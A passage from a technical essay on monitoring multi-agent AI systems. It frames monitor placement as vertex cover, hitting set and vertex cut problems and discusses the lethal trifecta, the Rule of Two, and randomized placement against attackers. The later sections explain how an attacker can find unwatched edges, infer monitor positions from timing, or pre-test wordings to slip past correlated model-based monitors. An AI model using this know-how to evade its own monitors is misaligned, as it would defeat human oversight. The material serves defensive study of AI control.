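Half of the original four components turn out not to need monitors. Tang and Zhang use larger graphs in which this share approaches two thirds. For every six original components in these graphs, the algorithm places about two monitors on the four that don't need them and at least two elsewhere. The minimum is two, so the factor can be made arbitrarily close to two.

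The result is far worse if the operator must make a final decision about each component as it arrives. Suppose the first component has no edges yet and gets no monitor, and then every later component has a risky edge only with the first. All the later components need monitors, although one on the first would have been enough. *Relaxing the Irrevocability Requirement for Online Graph Algorithms* (2017) gives the worst case for n components as n − 1 times the minimum number of monitors, or twice the minimum if the operator can add monitors to earlier components.

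With fractional monitors, the operator can do slightly better when each component arrives with its edges. The best known method achieves a factor of about 1.901, and Lu (2026) proved in *A New Lower Bound for Online Vertex Cover under Vertex Arrivals* that no method can achieve a factor below about 1.824.

Agents that start sub-agents often form a tree, which an operator can cover online by monitoring each agent when it starts its first sub-agent. This covers every edge because each edge joins an agent to one that it started. The rule uses at most twice the minimum number of monitors. Pairing each monitored agent at an even depth with one of its sub-agents gives a matching, and the same pairing at odd depths gives another. The larger matching has at least half as many pairs as there are monitored agents, and any cover needs a different monitor for each pair. In a chain of ten agents, the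 rule uses nine monitors, but the minimum is five.

For graphs of separate trees, *A 1.764-competitive algorithm for online fractional vertex cover on forests* (2026) improves the factor to 1.764 with fractional monitors. If a tree grows from a single root, the operator can turn the fractions into whole monitors without raising the expected number. The operator picks a random threshold t between 0 and 1 at the start, then monitors each agent at an even depth once its fraction reaches t and each agent at an odd depth once its fraction reaches 1 − t. The fractions at the two ends of an edge add up to at least 1, so at least one end always gets a monitor.

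### When monitors can move

Software monitors are often easy to move, so the online model is too strict for many systems. In dynamic vertex cover, edges appear and disappear, and the aim is to keep the cover small with few changes and little computation.

One method keeps a matching and monitors both ends of every edge in it. When a risky edge appears between two unmonitored components, the edge joins the matching and both components get monitors. When an edge of the matching disappears, the method checks each of its ends for an unmonitored neighbour. If an end has one, the edge between them joins the matching and the neighbour gets a monitor. Otherwise, all of that end's neighbours already have monitors, so its own can be removed. The cover is always at most twice the minimum size, and each change to the graph adds or removes at most two monitors.

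Some of these changes are unnecessary. Suppose the office assistant has monitors on P, S, K and C because P–S and K–C are in the matching, and the office then stops the planner from sending mail. This removes the edge P–S, and the matching now pairs P with W and S with F. The assistant now has six monitors, although the original four would still cover every edge. The operator can postpone changes like this, because removing an edge never uncovers another one. After many removals, though, the old cover may be much larger than the minimum.

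Searching through a component's neighbours can take a long time in a very large graph. *Fully Dynamic Set Cover* (2025) describes a 2017 algorithm that avoids this search and keeps the cover within a factor of 2 + ε of the smallest possible size, for any small ε. After each change to the graph, the number of monitors it adds or removes grows at most as log n, and the computation grows at most as the cube of log n. The simple method is fast enough for a system with a few thousand components.

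Both methods react only after an edge has appeared, so messages could cross it before it is monitored. An operator who controls the channel can prevent this by keeping it closed until the monitor is in place.

### Edges that follow a schedule

When the operator knows in advance when each edge will be active, monitors can work part-time. In *Temporal Vertex Cover with a Sliding Time Window*, Akrida, Mertzios and colleagues (2018) require that someone observe each edge at least once in every window of Δ consecutive time steps in which it is active at least once. They minimize the number of monitor shifts, where one shift means watching one component for one time step.

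Their algorithm first plans shifts for each edge separately. In the first period, it picks the last moment when the edge is active, then repeats this for the period that begins just after that moment. Suppose the file reader sends files to the mail sender at hours 1, 2, 4 and 6 of a six-hour day, and Δ is three hours. The first period is hours 1 to 3, so the algorithm picks hour 2. The next is hours 3 to 5, so it picks hour 4. Every three-hour period now includes an observation, which a single shift could not have achieved. The final plan combines the shifts for all the edges.

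If no component has more than d active edges at any moment, the algorithm's plan uses at most d times the minimum number of shifts. Each shift in an optimal plan observes at most d edges, so counting each shift once for every edge it observes gives a total of at most d times the number of shifts in that plan. This total is also at least the sum of the minimum number of shifts each edge would need on its own, and the algorithm uses no more shifts than that sum.

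*New Approximations for Temporal Vertex Cover on Always Star Temporal Graphs* (Heck and Akrida, 2026) studies systems in which one component at a time is the hub, such as a network whose members take turns as leader. Monitoring the current hub at every step requires at most 2Δ − 1 times the minimum amount of monitoring. A second algorithm reduces this factor to Δ − 1 when Δ is at least two. For periods of two steps (Δ = 2), the factor is 1, so the second algorithm's plan is optimal.

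In the example, nobody observes the transfers at hours 1 and 6. Spot checks can catch a fault that recurs, but an attacker who knows the schedule can act between them. If Δ is one, someone observes every active edge at every step, so the problem becomes an ordinary vertex cover at each step. Few agents follow a timetable closely enough for the operator to plan this way, although backups and other scheduled jobs do.

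### Edges that may or may not exist

An analyst who is unsure whether two components interact in a risky way may be able to test the pair. In stochastic vertex cover, the analyst has a list of possible edges, each of which exists independently with probability p, and wants to find a small cover of the edges that exist while testing as few pairs as possible. *Stochastic Vertex Cover with Few Queries* (Behnezhad, Blum and Derakhshan, 2021) gives a method for finding a cover within a factor of 2 + ε of the smallest possible size, using a number of tests per component that depends only on ε and p.

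van den Brand, Gørtz and colleagues (2026), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic Vertex Cover*, brought the factor down to 1 + ε, measured against the expected size of the minimum cover. The number of tests is proportional to n/(ε^5 p) for n components. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose a set of components to monitor without any tests, so that the number of possible edges among the rest stays within the allowance for tests. Among all such sets, take the one with the smallest expected total number of monitors.
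2. Test every possible edge among the remaining components.
3. Find a minimum cover of the edges that exist among them, and add it to the first set.

The result always covers every listed edge that exists, because each one either touches the first set or has been tested. So the analyst has tested every listed pair that ends up without a monitor.

Suppose each pair of components in a 100-component system has a 1% chance of being risky, and the operator can run at most 780 tests. If the operator monitors 60 components from the start, the other 40 form 780 pairs, which can all be tested. On average, the tests will find 7.8 risky pairs, each needing at most one more monitor, so the expected total is at most about 68 monitors. Testing all 4,950 pairs in the system would make it possible to find the minimum cover.

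The general guarantee has little practical use. For a factor of 1.1 and a p of one half, the paper's allowance is 400 million tests per component, and the total exceeds the number of pairs unless the system has at least 800 million components. The choice in the first step may also take impractically long to compute. An operator can still follow the same three steps with a smaller allowance, but without the guarantee on the number of monitors.

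The proof also assumes that edges exist independently of one another. Van den Brand and colleagues note that with even mild correlation, achieving any factor below 3/2 requires many more tests. In Anthropic's evaluations, a single setting opened thousands of connections, so independence would have been a poor assumption. But such correlation also makes some tests more informative. One attempt to load a public web page from inside the test environment would probably have revealed the open connection.

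## Dangers that need three or more components

A risky edge stands for harm that needs exactly two components, but some harms need more. Suppose the office assistant's deployer puts a package of code into service only when a release request received by mail matches an approval file in a shared folder. An attacker who can both send mail and add a file to that folder can release any package. This harm needs the mail reader M, the file reader F and the deployer D, so no pair of them is risky.

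A danger that needs three or more components is called a hyperedge, in this case {M, F, D}. The cover {P, K, C, S} puts a monitor on at least one end of each of the nine risky edges, but on none of these three components, so the attack could run from start to finish unobserved.

A hitting set is a set of components that includes at least one member of every hyperedge. An ordinary edge is a hyperedge with two members, so a vertex cover is a hitting set for pairs. The office assistant's other four minimum covers all include at least one member of the new danger: {P, K, C, F} includes F, {P, K, D, S} includes D, {P, K, D, F} includes both, and {W, M, C, S} includes M. Listing the danger therefore requires no extra monitor here. It does rule out {P, K, C, S}, which seemed the safest of the five when the analyst might have missed an edge. An office that wants to keep that cover has to add a fifth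 monitor.

Four monitors would still be enough for this system if any two dangers with three components each were added, but adding three such dangers can require a fifth monitor. This happens with {P, K, F}, {W, M, F} and {W, M, S}. Four of the four-monitor covers contain P and K, and each of them has no component from one of the last two dangers. The remaining four-monitor cover, {W, M, C, S}, has no component from the first.

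An analyst can avoid hyperedges by drawing an ordinary risky edge between two of the components in the danger. If F–D becomes an edge, any cover must include F or D, so it contains at least one component of {M, F, D}. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because it rules out {W, M, C, S}, which already covers the danger by monitoring M.

### Agents that are safe apart and unsafe together

Many developers test agents and tools one at a time. Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that such tests can't guarantee that the whole system is safe, because two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability alone may reach it together.

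In Spera's model, a capability is something a system can do, such as reading a file. Each rule lists some capabilities and what they unlock, and applies only when all the listed capabilities are present. An agent can reach the capabilities it starts with and any it gains by applying the rules until nothing new appears. It is safe if none of these is forbidden.

The proof needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, under which u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. Only f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ and an agent with only u₂ are each safe, because neither can apply the rule. If they pool their capabilities, they can apply it and reach f.

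Spera compares this with a graph in which an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough to get v. Every path in the graph starts from a single capability, so if two agents can reach a capability together, one of them can already reach it alone. The failure can't appear in the graph unless someone adds an artificial vertex for "u₁ and u₂ together".

These arrows differ from risky edges. The monitoring model would join u₁ and u₂ with a risky edge, and any vertex cover would include at least one of them. But risky edges can't represent a danger that needs three agents. If f needs u₁, u₂ and u₃, every pair of agents is safe but the group of three is not, as with M, F and D.

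A counterexample this small shows that a guarantee is impossible, but not that combinations are often dangerous. Spera kept it minimal on purpose and notes that logicians and security researchers have long known the same effect. Checking a whole system is still easy when the rules are known. A program can count each rule's missing inputs, lower the count when an input appears, and apply the rule when the count reaches zero. The running time grows in proportion to the total length of the rules. To confirm that a set of capabilities is a minimal danger, a program can run the check on the whole set and then again with each member removed in turn.

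There may be far too many minimal dangerous combinations to list. Suppose a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients, and each ingredient has its own two tools, either of which can supply it. The 40 tools then form 2^20, or about a million, minimal dangerous combinations. Two monitors are still enough if they watch both tools for any one ingredient, because every combination includes one of those tools.

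Spera also examined 900 task traces from two public collections and found that 42.6% had at least one step that needed several inputs at once (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). Most such steps are presumably ordinary. In Spera's example of booking a trip, comparing prices needs the traveller's profile, the flight results and the hotel results. The study is decent evidence that pairwise graphs misdescribe many everyday tasks, though replications on two more collections were still pending. It didn't measure harm, so it doesn't show how many of those tasks hide a danger.

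Two components can be enough to make an unsafe combination. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested six leading language models that refuse harmful requests when asked alone. That safety did not carry over when one model delegated work to another, and some of the failures led to harmful tool calls. This involves only two models, a superior and a subordinate, so an ordinary risky edge can represent it.

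Someone still has to write the rules, and no program can write a complete set for agents that can write and run code. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program and starts a dangerous one if the first ever finishes. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous means predicting whether the harmless program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Fixed limits on memory, values and running time make the question decidable but PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can answer it unless every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory can also be solved in polynomial time. Analysts therefore have to work from a coarser list of dangers.

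### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known coarse list of dangerous combinations, in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), has one entry: an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Language models tend to follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably tell where those instructions came from. A stranger can therefore write text that gets the agent to fetch a private file and send it out. This theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

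In the office assistant, {M, F, S} is a trifecta. The graph already marks F–S as a risky edge. This is more cautious, because it counts passing a private file to the mail sender as dangerous whether or not a stranger asked for it. One tool can also supply two of the three ingredients, as W does because web addresses can carry text out, so W and F are enough to complete the trifecta. Willison describes a GitHub connector that supplied all three by itself.

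*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) covers 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models. Of these tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two servers offered all three abilities, so the dangerous combination will usually arise when a user connects tools from different servers.

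There are about 37.6 million ways to pick one of these tools for each role. If every such choice is a danger, the smallest hitting set consists of the 190 tools that send data out. Any smaller set would leave at least one tool unmonitored in each role, and those tools would form a danger with no monitor. By the same argument, if a single agent has ten tools that read outside text, four that read private data and two that send data out, monitoring the two senders covers all 80 combinations. Vendors seem to have reached a similar answer, since Willison reports that they usually fixed such flaws by closing the outward channel.

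That role may not stay the smallest. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a finding by Stein that tools that directly change their surroundings rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

Sorting tools into roles is also the only practical way to handle a very large collection. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected 1,328,233 tool specifications, which form about 4 × 10^17 triples. Labelling each tool once is a large but feasible job. Reviewers for *Parasites in the Toolchain* needed about 21 seconds per tool to check labels proposed by a language model. At that rate, checking the larger collection would take about 7,700 hours.

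Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for instance with a person who approves its actions. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details, but asks the user to confirm every booking. A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems has to avoid untrusted sources instead. An agent can also switch which two it has within a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its outward channel before it opens any private data. The rule adapts Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser developers not to combine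 untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same code.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's version because the trifecta covers only data theft, while "changes state" also covers other kinds of damage. In a later addition to that post, Willison objected that untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. This seems right, since a stranger's instructions could make the office assistant deploy broken code without touching any private files. In the hypergraph, the analyst can therefore replace the triple with that pair, because every set that touches the pair also touches the triple.

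Software can search for these combinations in a real set of tools. Invariant Labs (2025) released a preview of a method called toxic flow analysis, which has three steps:

1. Draw a graph of the order in which an agent could use its tools.
2. Label each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could carry data out.
3. Search the graph for sequences that would violate security, and score them.

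The company argues that a proper analysis has to consider every subset of an agent's tools, since the agent may combine them in any way. Twenty tools have more than a million subsets, but the labels reduce the search to a few patterns. The announcement doesn't report how often the method misses flows or raises false alarms. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* still placed the method under "Assess", the consultancy's category for techniques worth exploring. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) follows data into and out of MCP servers, because text that one tool returns can later affect how the agent uses another.

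### Finding a small hitting set

The matching algorithm for vertex cover extends to hyperedges if it monitors every member of each danger it picks. If no danger has more than d members, the algorithm uses at most d times the minimum number of monitors, by the same argument as for edges.

Guruswami, Sachdeva and Saket report in *Inapproximability of Minimum Vertex Cover on k-Uniform k-Partite Hypergraphs* that the best known algorithms improve on this factor only marginally. Earlier researchers had proved that guaranteeing a fixed factor below d − 1 is NP-hard, and that guaranteeing one below d is also NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. OpenAI's proof has since established the conjecture, so the limit is three for dangers with three members, compared with two for ordinary edges.

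Known roles make the problem easier to approximate. Suppose each component has exactly one of d roles and every danger takes one component from each. László Lovász showed that the best fractional solution is then at least 2/d of the true minimum, which gives a factor of d/2. For three roles, the factor is 1.5. One way to reach it uses random thresholds:

1. Solve the same linear program as for vertex cover, except that the numbers of the three components in every danger must add up to at least 1.
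2. Pick a random number u between 0 and 1. Let v be u + ½ if u is below ½, and u − ½ otherwise. Let w be 1½ − u − v.
3. Multiply u, v and w by ⅔ to get one threshold for each role. Monitor every component whose number reaches the threshold for its role.

If u is 0.3, then v is 0.8 and w is 0.4, and the thresholds are 0.2, about 0.53 and about 0.27. The thresholds always add up to 1, so at least one of the three numbers in any danger reaches its threshold. Each threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and ⅔, so a component with the number x gets a monitor with probability at most 1.5x. The expected number of monitors is therefore at most 1.5 times the fractional total, and that total is no larger than the minimum number of monitors needed.

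With two roles, the factor d/2 equals one, which agrees with König's theorem that two-sided graphs have fast exact solutions. For three or more roles, Guruswami and colleagues showed that the Unique Games Conjecture rules out any fixed factor below d/2, and this limit now also holds without the conjecture. Real tools don't perfectly fit the assumption that each has only one role. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, 19 of the 1,062 tools with any of the three roles had more than one.

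For a system small enough to solve exactly, the integer program for vertex cover needs only one extra constraint for each danger. For the office assistant, this constraint requires the variables for M, F and D to add up to at least 1.

Lawmakers face the same problem if they want to prevent bad outcomes with as few bans as possible. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, describe three factories that each have to dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish survive if two factories dump on the same day, but not if all three do. A simple timetable would give each factory its own day and ban it from dumping on the other two days, which makes six bans. Three bans are enough if the law bans a different factory each day.

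Each day has one prohibited outcome, which consists of three actions, one by each factory. Shi and Naumov prove that a law prevents every prohibited outcome exactly when it bans at least one action in each, so the banned actions form a hitting set. Finding the smallest such law is NP-hard, and approximation algorithms for hitting sets apply directly. The Rule of Two works the same way, since it removes one property from every agent that would otherwise have all three.

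Shi and Naumov also study laws that ensure only that someone is responsible for any disaster. One ban is enough for this. If factory A may not dump on the first day, either of the others can dump that day without killing the fish, whatever the third factory does. If the fish die anyway, either A broke the law or the other two passed up a safe choice.

### Joining the monitors' records

Banning one component of a dangerous combination prevents the harm, as long as the agents obey the ban, but monitoring one component may not detect the harm. A monitor at either end of an ordinary risky edge observes the whole exchange, while a monitor on one member of a hyperedge may observe only a part that looks harmless.

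In the office assistant, a monitor on M would see an ordinary release request, and a monitor on F would see the deployer fetch an approval file. Only a monitor on D would see both the request and the file arrive. The hitting set {W, M, C, S} covers this danger through M but leaves D unmonitored, so it would probably miss the attack.

An analyst can set a stricter requirement by adding an edge for every exchange that the danger uses and covering those edges too. Here the edges are M–D and F–D. Of the five minimum covers, only {P, K, D, S} and {P, K, D, F} cover both, so the stricter requirement still needs no extra monitor. If each of the three components exchanged something with the other two, covering the exchanges would take two monitors, and someone would have to compare the two monitors' observations.

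Sometimes the components' outputs become dangerous only when someone combines them outside the system. Suppose a team consists of a manager, two engineers and two designers. One agent asks the payroll database for the team's total pay, another for the engineers' total, and a third for the designers' total. No two of the answers reveal what any one person earns, but anyone who has all three can subtract the engineers' and designers' totals from the team's and learn the manager's pay. Three monitors with separate records, one for each agent, would approve all three requests because each is reasonable on its own.

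A better detector for single requests doesn't solve this. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) prove that if a monitor sees only one part, its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the statistical distance between harmful and ordinary parts. If that distance is 0.02 and the monitor raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary parts, it catches at most 7% of the harmful ones. They also found that viewing the parts together can restore the signal, though a wider view alone may not be enough.

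Records in a shared log need something to match on, such as the name of a package or a team, before they can be joined. If three monitors each record 1,000 events a day, there are a billion ways to combine one event from each. The log must also go back far enough to hold both halves of an attack that waits in memory for weeks, which it can't do if the office deletes it every night. However, the joined log is itself a target, because whoever holds it can read the mail, the files and the payroll queries together.

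Joined records also let researchers measure how far harm spreads. *HARP* (2026) uses traces of whole runs to compare the deviation that attacked agents or corrupted channels contribute with the deviation that builds up across all the agents. A record of the attacked agent alone would give only the first. The paper's test cases include colluding agents and harm that persists in memory.

### Dangers that are whole paths

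Some harm occurs only after passing through a chain of components. Suppose the office worries only about strangers' text that enters at W or M and affects what S sends or D deploys. The components on each path from an entrance to an exit then form a hyperedge, and the office must monitor at least one component on every path. A set of components that includes at least one from every path is called a vertex cut.

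Monitors on P and C are enough. Without those two components, W and M can reach only K and each other, S is connected only to F, and D is connected to nothing. One monitor is not enough, because the paths W–P–S and M–K–C–D share no component.

Karl Menger proved in 1927 that this kind of argument always works, because the smallest vertex cut has as many members as the largest collection of paths that share no component. A minimum cut is therefore easy to find, even when there are a huge number of paths. For example, ten entrances might lead through eight layers of ten components to ten exits, with every component linked to all those in the next layer. There are then 10^10 direct routes, but a cut needs only ten components.

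The standard method adds paths one at a time, rerouting earlier paths when they block a new one. Suppose the first path is W–P–C–D. A second path from M can reach K and then C, but the first path already uses C. The method reroutes the first path from P to S, which frees C and D for the second. The result is W–P–S and M–K–C–D. When no rerouting can add another path, the points where the search is blocked form a minimum cut. Each round takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and the number of rounds is at most one more than the size of the cut.

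König's theorem is a special case of Menger's theorem. Suppose one side of a two-sided graph is the entrances and the other is the exits. Every edge is then a path, so a cut is a vertex cover, and a set of paths that share no component is a matching. A smallest vertex cut can also be found efficiently when monitors differ in cost, and in graphs that aren't two-sided, where finding a smallest vertex cover becomes NP-hard.

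The office assistant has six minimum cuts: {W, M}, {P, K}, {P, C}, {P, D}, {S, C} and {S, D}. Monitors at the entrances can stop hostile text before it spreads, but they have to assess it before anyone knows how it will be used. Monitors at the exits can check the action itself, but there is little time left to stop it.

A cut can be much smaller than a cover because it requires less. With monitors only on P and C, strangers' text can enter the memory unobserved. A private file can also leave unobserved along F–S, since that path doesn't start at W or M. Some paths are checked only once. Text that goes from W through P to S is monitored only at P, so no other monitor can catch a mistake made there.

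The cut also depends on nine assumptions about missing edges, compared with six for the cover {P, K, C, S}. Each of W, M and K can be paired with each of F, S and D, and a channel between any of these nine pairs would open a path around both monitors. The direction of messages also matters for a cut, though not for a vertex cover. If messages can pass along an edge in only one direction, some paths in the undirected graph can't occur, and a smaller cut may be enough.

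Menger's theorem applies when there is one group of entrances and one group of exits. Suppose instead that an assistant serves three clients and nothing may pass unobserved between any two of their data stores. If the stores themselves can't have monitors, finding the smallest set of components that touches every path between them is NP-hard, whereas with two clients the problem is an ordinary minimum vertex cut.

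## Too few monitors, and monitors that miss things

An office with only two or three monitors has to leave some risky edges uncovered. Even a full cover can fail, because a monitor may read a harmful message and let it pass.

### Choosing monitors on a smaller budget

With a budget of k monitors, an operator can try to cover as many risky edges as possible. The best choices for the office assistant are:

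| Monitors | A best choice | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 4 |
| 2 | P, K | 7 |
| 3 | P, K, S | 8 |
| 4 | P, K, C, S | 9 |

Monitors on the planner and the memory cover seven of the nine edges, and each later monitor adds only one. If the office worries mainly about accidents, which could happen on any edge, it might reasonably stop at two monitors. But the two uncovered edges are F–S, along which a private file can leave, and C–D, along which bad code can go into service. The office can account for these risks by weighting the edges. If F–S counts as much as five ordinary edges, the best place for a single monitor is the mail sender, which covers a total weight of 6, rather than the planner, which covers 4.

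Choosing k vertices to cover as many edges as possible is called the maximum k-vertex cover problem. It is NP-hard, since a fast algorithm for it could find a minimum cover by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until every edge is covered. It remains NP-hard on two-sided graphs, where finding a minimum cover is easy.

The greedy method, which repeatedly monitors the component with the most uncovered edges, has no constant-factor guarantee for finding a minimum cover. With a budget of k monitors, however, it always covers at least 63% as many edges as the best k monitors. Suppose the monitors chosen so far cover s fewer edges than the best k would. Adding the best k would cover at least s new edges, so at least one of them would cover s/k or more. The next greedy choice covers at least as many, which reduces the shortfall to at most (1 − 1/k)s. The shortfall starts at the best total, so after k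 choices it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that total, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

On the office assistant, the greedy method finds an optimal choice for any number of monitors. It does slightly worse on Magentic-One's orchestrator and three workers, where each worker has its own tool. The method picks the orchestrator first because it has three channels and each worker has two. With three monitors, it covers five of the six channels, while monitoring the three workers would cover all six.

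Other algorithms have better guarantees. According to *A polynomial time approximation schema for maximum k-vertex cover in bipartite graphs* (2019), the best ratio for general graphs was 3/4 until *A Note on Max k-Vertex Cover* (2018) raised it to 0.92. Per Austrin and Aleksa Stanković showed in 2019 that the Unique Games Conjecture rules out any ratio above about 0.93. OpenAI has since proved the conjecture, so that limit now depends only on the usual assumption that P and NP differ. For two-sided graphs, *A 0.821-ratio purely combinatorial algorithm for maximum k-vertex cover in bipartite graphs* (2014) reached the ratio in its title without linear programming. The 2019 approximation schema can get as close to the best total as one likes, but takes longer to run.

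Partial coverage works better when harm has to cross several edges. In *Sniffer deployment in urban area for human trajectory reconstruction and contact tracing*, Huchet, Guillaume and Ghamri-Doudane (2022) studied where to put sensors that pick up wireless signals from passing people's devices. They began with a vertex cover of the street map of downtown Cologne, which has 1,080 intersections. They then repeatedly kept the most central intersection in the cover and dropped others close to it. With sensors at fewer than 20% of the intersections, they could follow more than 95% of 51,695 simulated journeys. They counted a journey as followed if at least a fifth of its intersections were monitored.

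The lost journeys were mostly short, and almost 40% of the journeys that covered four street sections were lost. The spacing of the sensors was chosen with the journeys already known, so a real deployment would probably do somewhat worse. Similarly, a sparse set of monitors has several chances to catch an attack that passes through six components of an AI system, but may have no chance to catch one that needs only the edge F–S.

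### When the attacker knows where the monitors are

Any fixed set of monitors that is not a vertex cover leaves at least one edge unwatched, and an attacker who knows the placement can use that edge every time without being detected. In the office, monitors on P and K cover 78% of the edges, but an attacker who can choose between edges will use an unwatched one to mail out a file.

The office can avoid this by choosing the placement at random. If it picks k of the four members of the cover {P, K, C, S}, with every choice equally likely, each member has a monitor with probability k/4. Each risky edge has at least one end in the cover, so the office watches it with probability at least k/4. With two monitors, the office watches each risky edge at least half of the time.

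No other method can guarantee more, because the attacker can pick one of the four disjoint edges W–K, M–P, F–S and C–D at random. Each monitor covers at most one of these edges, so k monitors catch the attack with probability at most k/4, however the office places them. The same reasoning works for any two-sided graph, because by König's theorem the smallest cover and the largest matching have the same size.

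Some random placements are still better than others. With two monitors, the office could toss a coin to choose between monitoring {P, K} and {C, S}. Every edge would then have a monitor at least half of the time, and the edges P–C, P–S and K–C would always have one. The coin toss covers an average of six edges, compared with 5.5 for a random pair from the cover and seven for always monitoring {P, K}. If harm is accidental and spread evenly, the office therefore loses coverage of one edge in nine by being unpredictable.

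Another advantage of the coin toss is that both possible pairs, {P, K} and {C, S}, are minimum vertex cuts of the assistant. Whichever pair the coin selects, hostile text that enters at W or M must pass a monitor before it can affect what S sends or D deploys. Only harm that needs a single edge, or that stops partway, can escape the monitors.

On graphs that aren't two-sided, placing a single monitor at random within a minimum cover may not be the best strategy. A minimum cover of a triangle has two components, and choosing between them at random guarantees only a ½ chance of covering any given edge. Choosing among all three components at random raises that chance to ⅔. The best guarantee for a single monitor is always 1 divided by the fractional total from the linear program for vertex cover, which is 1.5 for a triangle.

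Mathieu Dahan, Lina Sela and Saurabh Amin study a general version of this game in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2022), where each detector position can watch an arbitrary set of targets. A smallest set of positions that watches every target replaces the cover, and a largest set of targets such that no position can watch two of them replaces the matching. When these sets differ in size, they give lower and upper bounds on the best detection rate. Dahan and his colleagues also ask how few detectors can guarantee a chosen detection rate, and they tested their method on water networks. For the office assistant, guaranteeing a 75% detection rate takes three monitors.

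Marios Mavronicolas and colleagues reversed the roles in *A Network Game with Attackers and a Protector Entity* (2005). Attackers hide at vertices, and a defender scans one edge and catches any attacker at either end. They proved that this game has no equilibrium in which everyone makes a fixed choice, and they found an efficient way to compute an equilibrium with random choices on bipartite graphs. In the office assistant, an attacker would hide at W, M, F or D with equal probability. No edge joins any two of these, so a scan catches the attacker with probability at most ¼. The defender can guarantee ¼ by scanning one of the four disjoint edges at random, since together they contain all eight components.

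These results assume that the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the coin toss. If messages take longer when a monitor reads them, the attacker might work out the outcome and wait until a useful edge is unwatched. Tossing the coin more often leaves less time to use that information. It also helps against an attacker who has to attack repeatedly. If the coin is tossed again before each attempt, the chance that three attempts all use an unwatched edge is at most one in eight.

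### When monitors make mistakes

So far, we have assumed that a monitor catches every harmful exchange it sees. Suppose instead that each monitor catches 80% of them, and that the monitors at the two ends of an edge miss exchanges independently. A harmful exchange then has a 20% chance of going undetected on an edge with one monitor and a 4% chance on an edge with two.

The cover {P, K, C, S} has monitors on both ends of P–C, P–S and K–C and on one end of the other six edges. If harm is spread evenly over the nine edges, the average chance of a miss is (3 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.2)/9, or about 14.7%. The five minimum covers are no longer equally good:

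| Minimum cover | Edges with two monitors | Average chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| {P, K, C, S} | 3 | 14.7% |
| {P, K, C, F} | 2 | 16.4% |
| {P, K, D, S} | 1 | 18.2% |
| {P, K, D, F} or {W, M, C, S} | 0 | 20% |

The more risky edges a cover's members have in total, the more edges have a monitor at both ends. But each of these covers still has an edge with only one monitor, which an attacker can find and use to keep the chance of a miss at 20%. Adding a fifth monitor, on the web reader, to {P, K, C, S} would reduce the average chance of a miss to 11.1% but leave M–P, M–K, F–S and C–D with one monitor each.

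Requiring monitors on both ends of every edge means monitoring every component that has a risky edge. The office assistant would need eight monitors instead of four, and a hub with 99 other components around it would need 100 instead of one. Putting two monitors on each member of the cover also gives every edge at least two checks, and it can take fewer monitors. The hub would need only two. The office assistant would still need eight, but edges such as P–C would get four checks. If all the monitors made mistakes independently, the average chance of a miss would be about 2.7%, compared with 4% for one monitor on every component.

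However, two monitors on the same component read the same messages with the same background information, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Monitors at opposite ends of a connection may have different information. When the file reader passes a document to the mail sender, the monitor on F may have data showing that the document is private, while the one on S may have data showing that the recipient is a stranger. An attacker who takes over one component and falsifies its reports could also hide the real messages from both of its monitors, but not from the monitor at the other end.

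Similar monitors can make the same errors even on different components. If they all run on the same language model with the same instructions, a message that gets past one will probably get past the others. An attacker can also test wordings on a copy of the model beforehand. If, when one monitor misses something, the monitor at the other end of the edge misses it half of the time instead of a fifth, the chance of a miss on an edge with two monitors rises from 4% to 10%, and the average for {P, K, C, S} rises to 16.7%. If the two monitors always make the same mistakes, the second one doesn't reduce misses at all.

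Using models from different companies may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on test questions and a job-applicant screening task. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. These tasks aren't monitoring, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they are good evidence against assuming that monitors make independent errors.

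The operator also has to decide whether to block a message when only one of two monitors flags it. Suppose each monitor catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, independently of the other. Blocking a message when either monitor flags it catches 96% of harmful messages but also blocks almost 2% of harmless ones. Requiring both to flag it reduces false alarms to one in 10,000 harmless messages, but catches only 64% of harmful ones, which is less than one monitor would catch alone.

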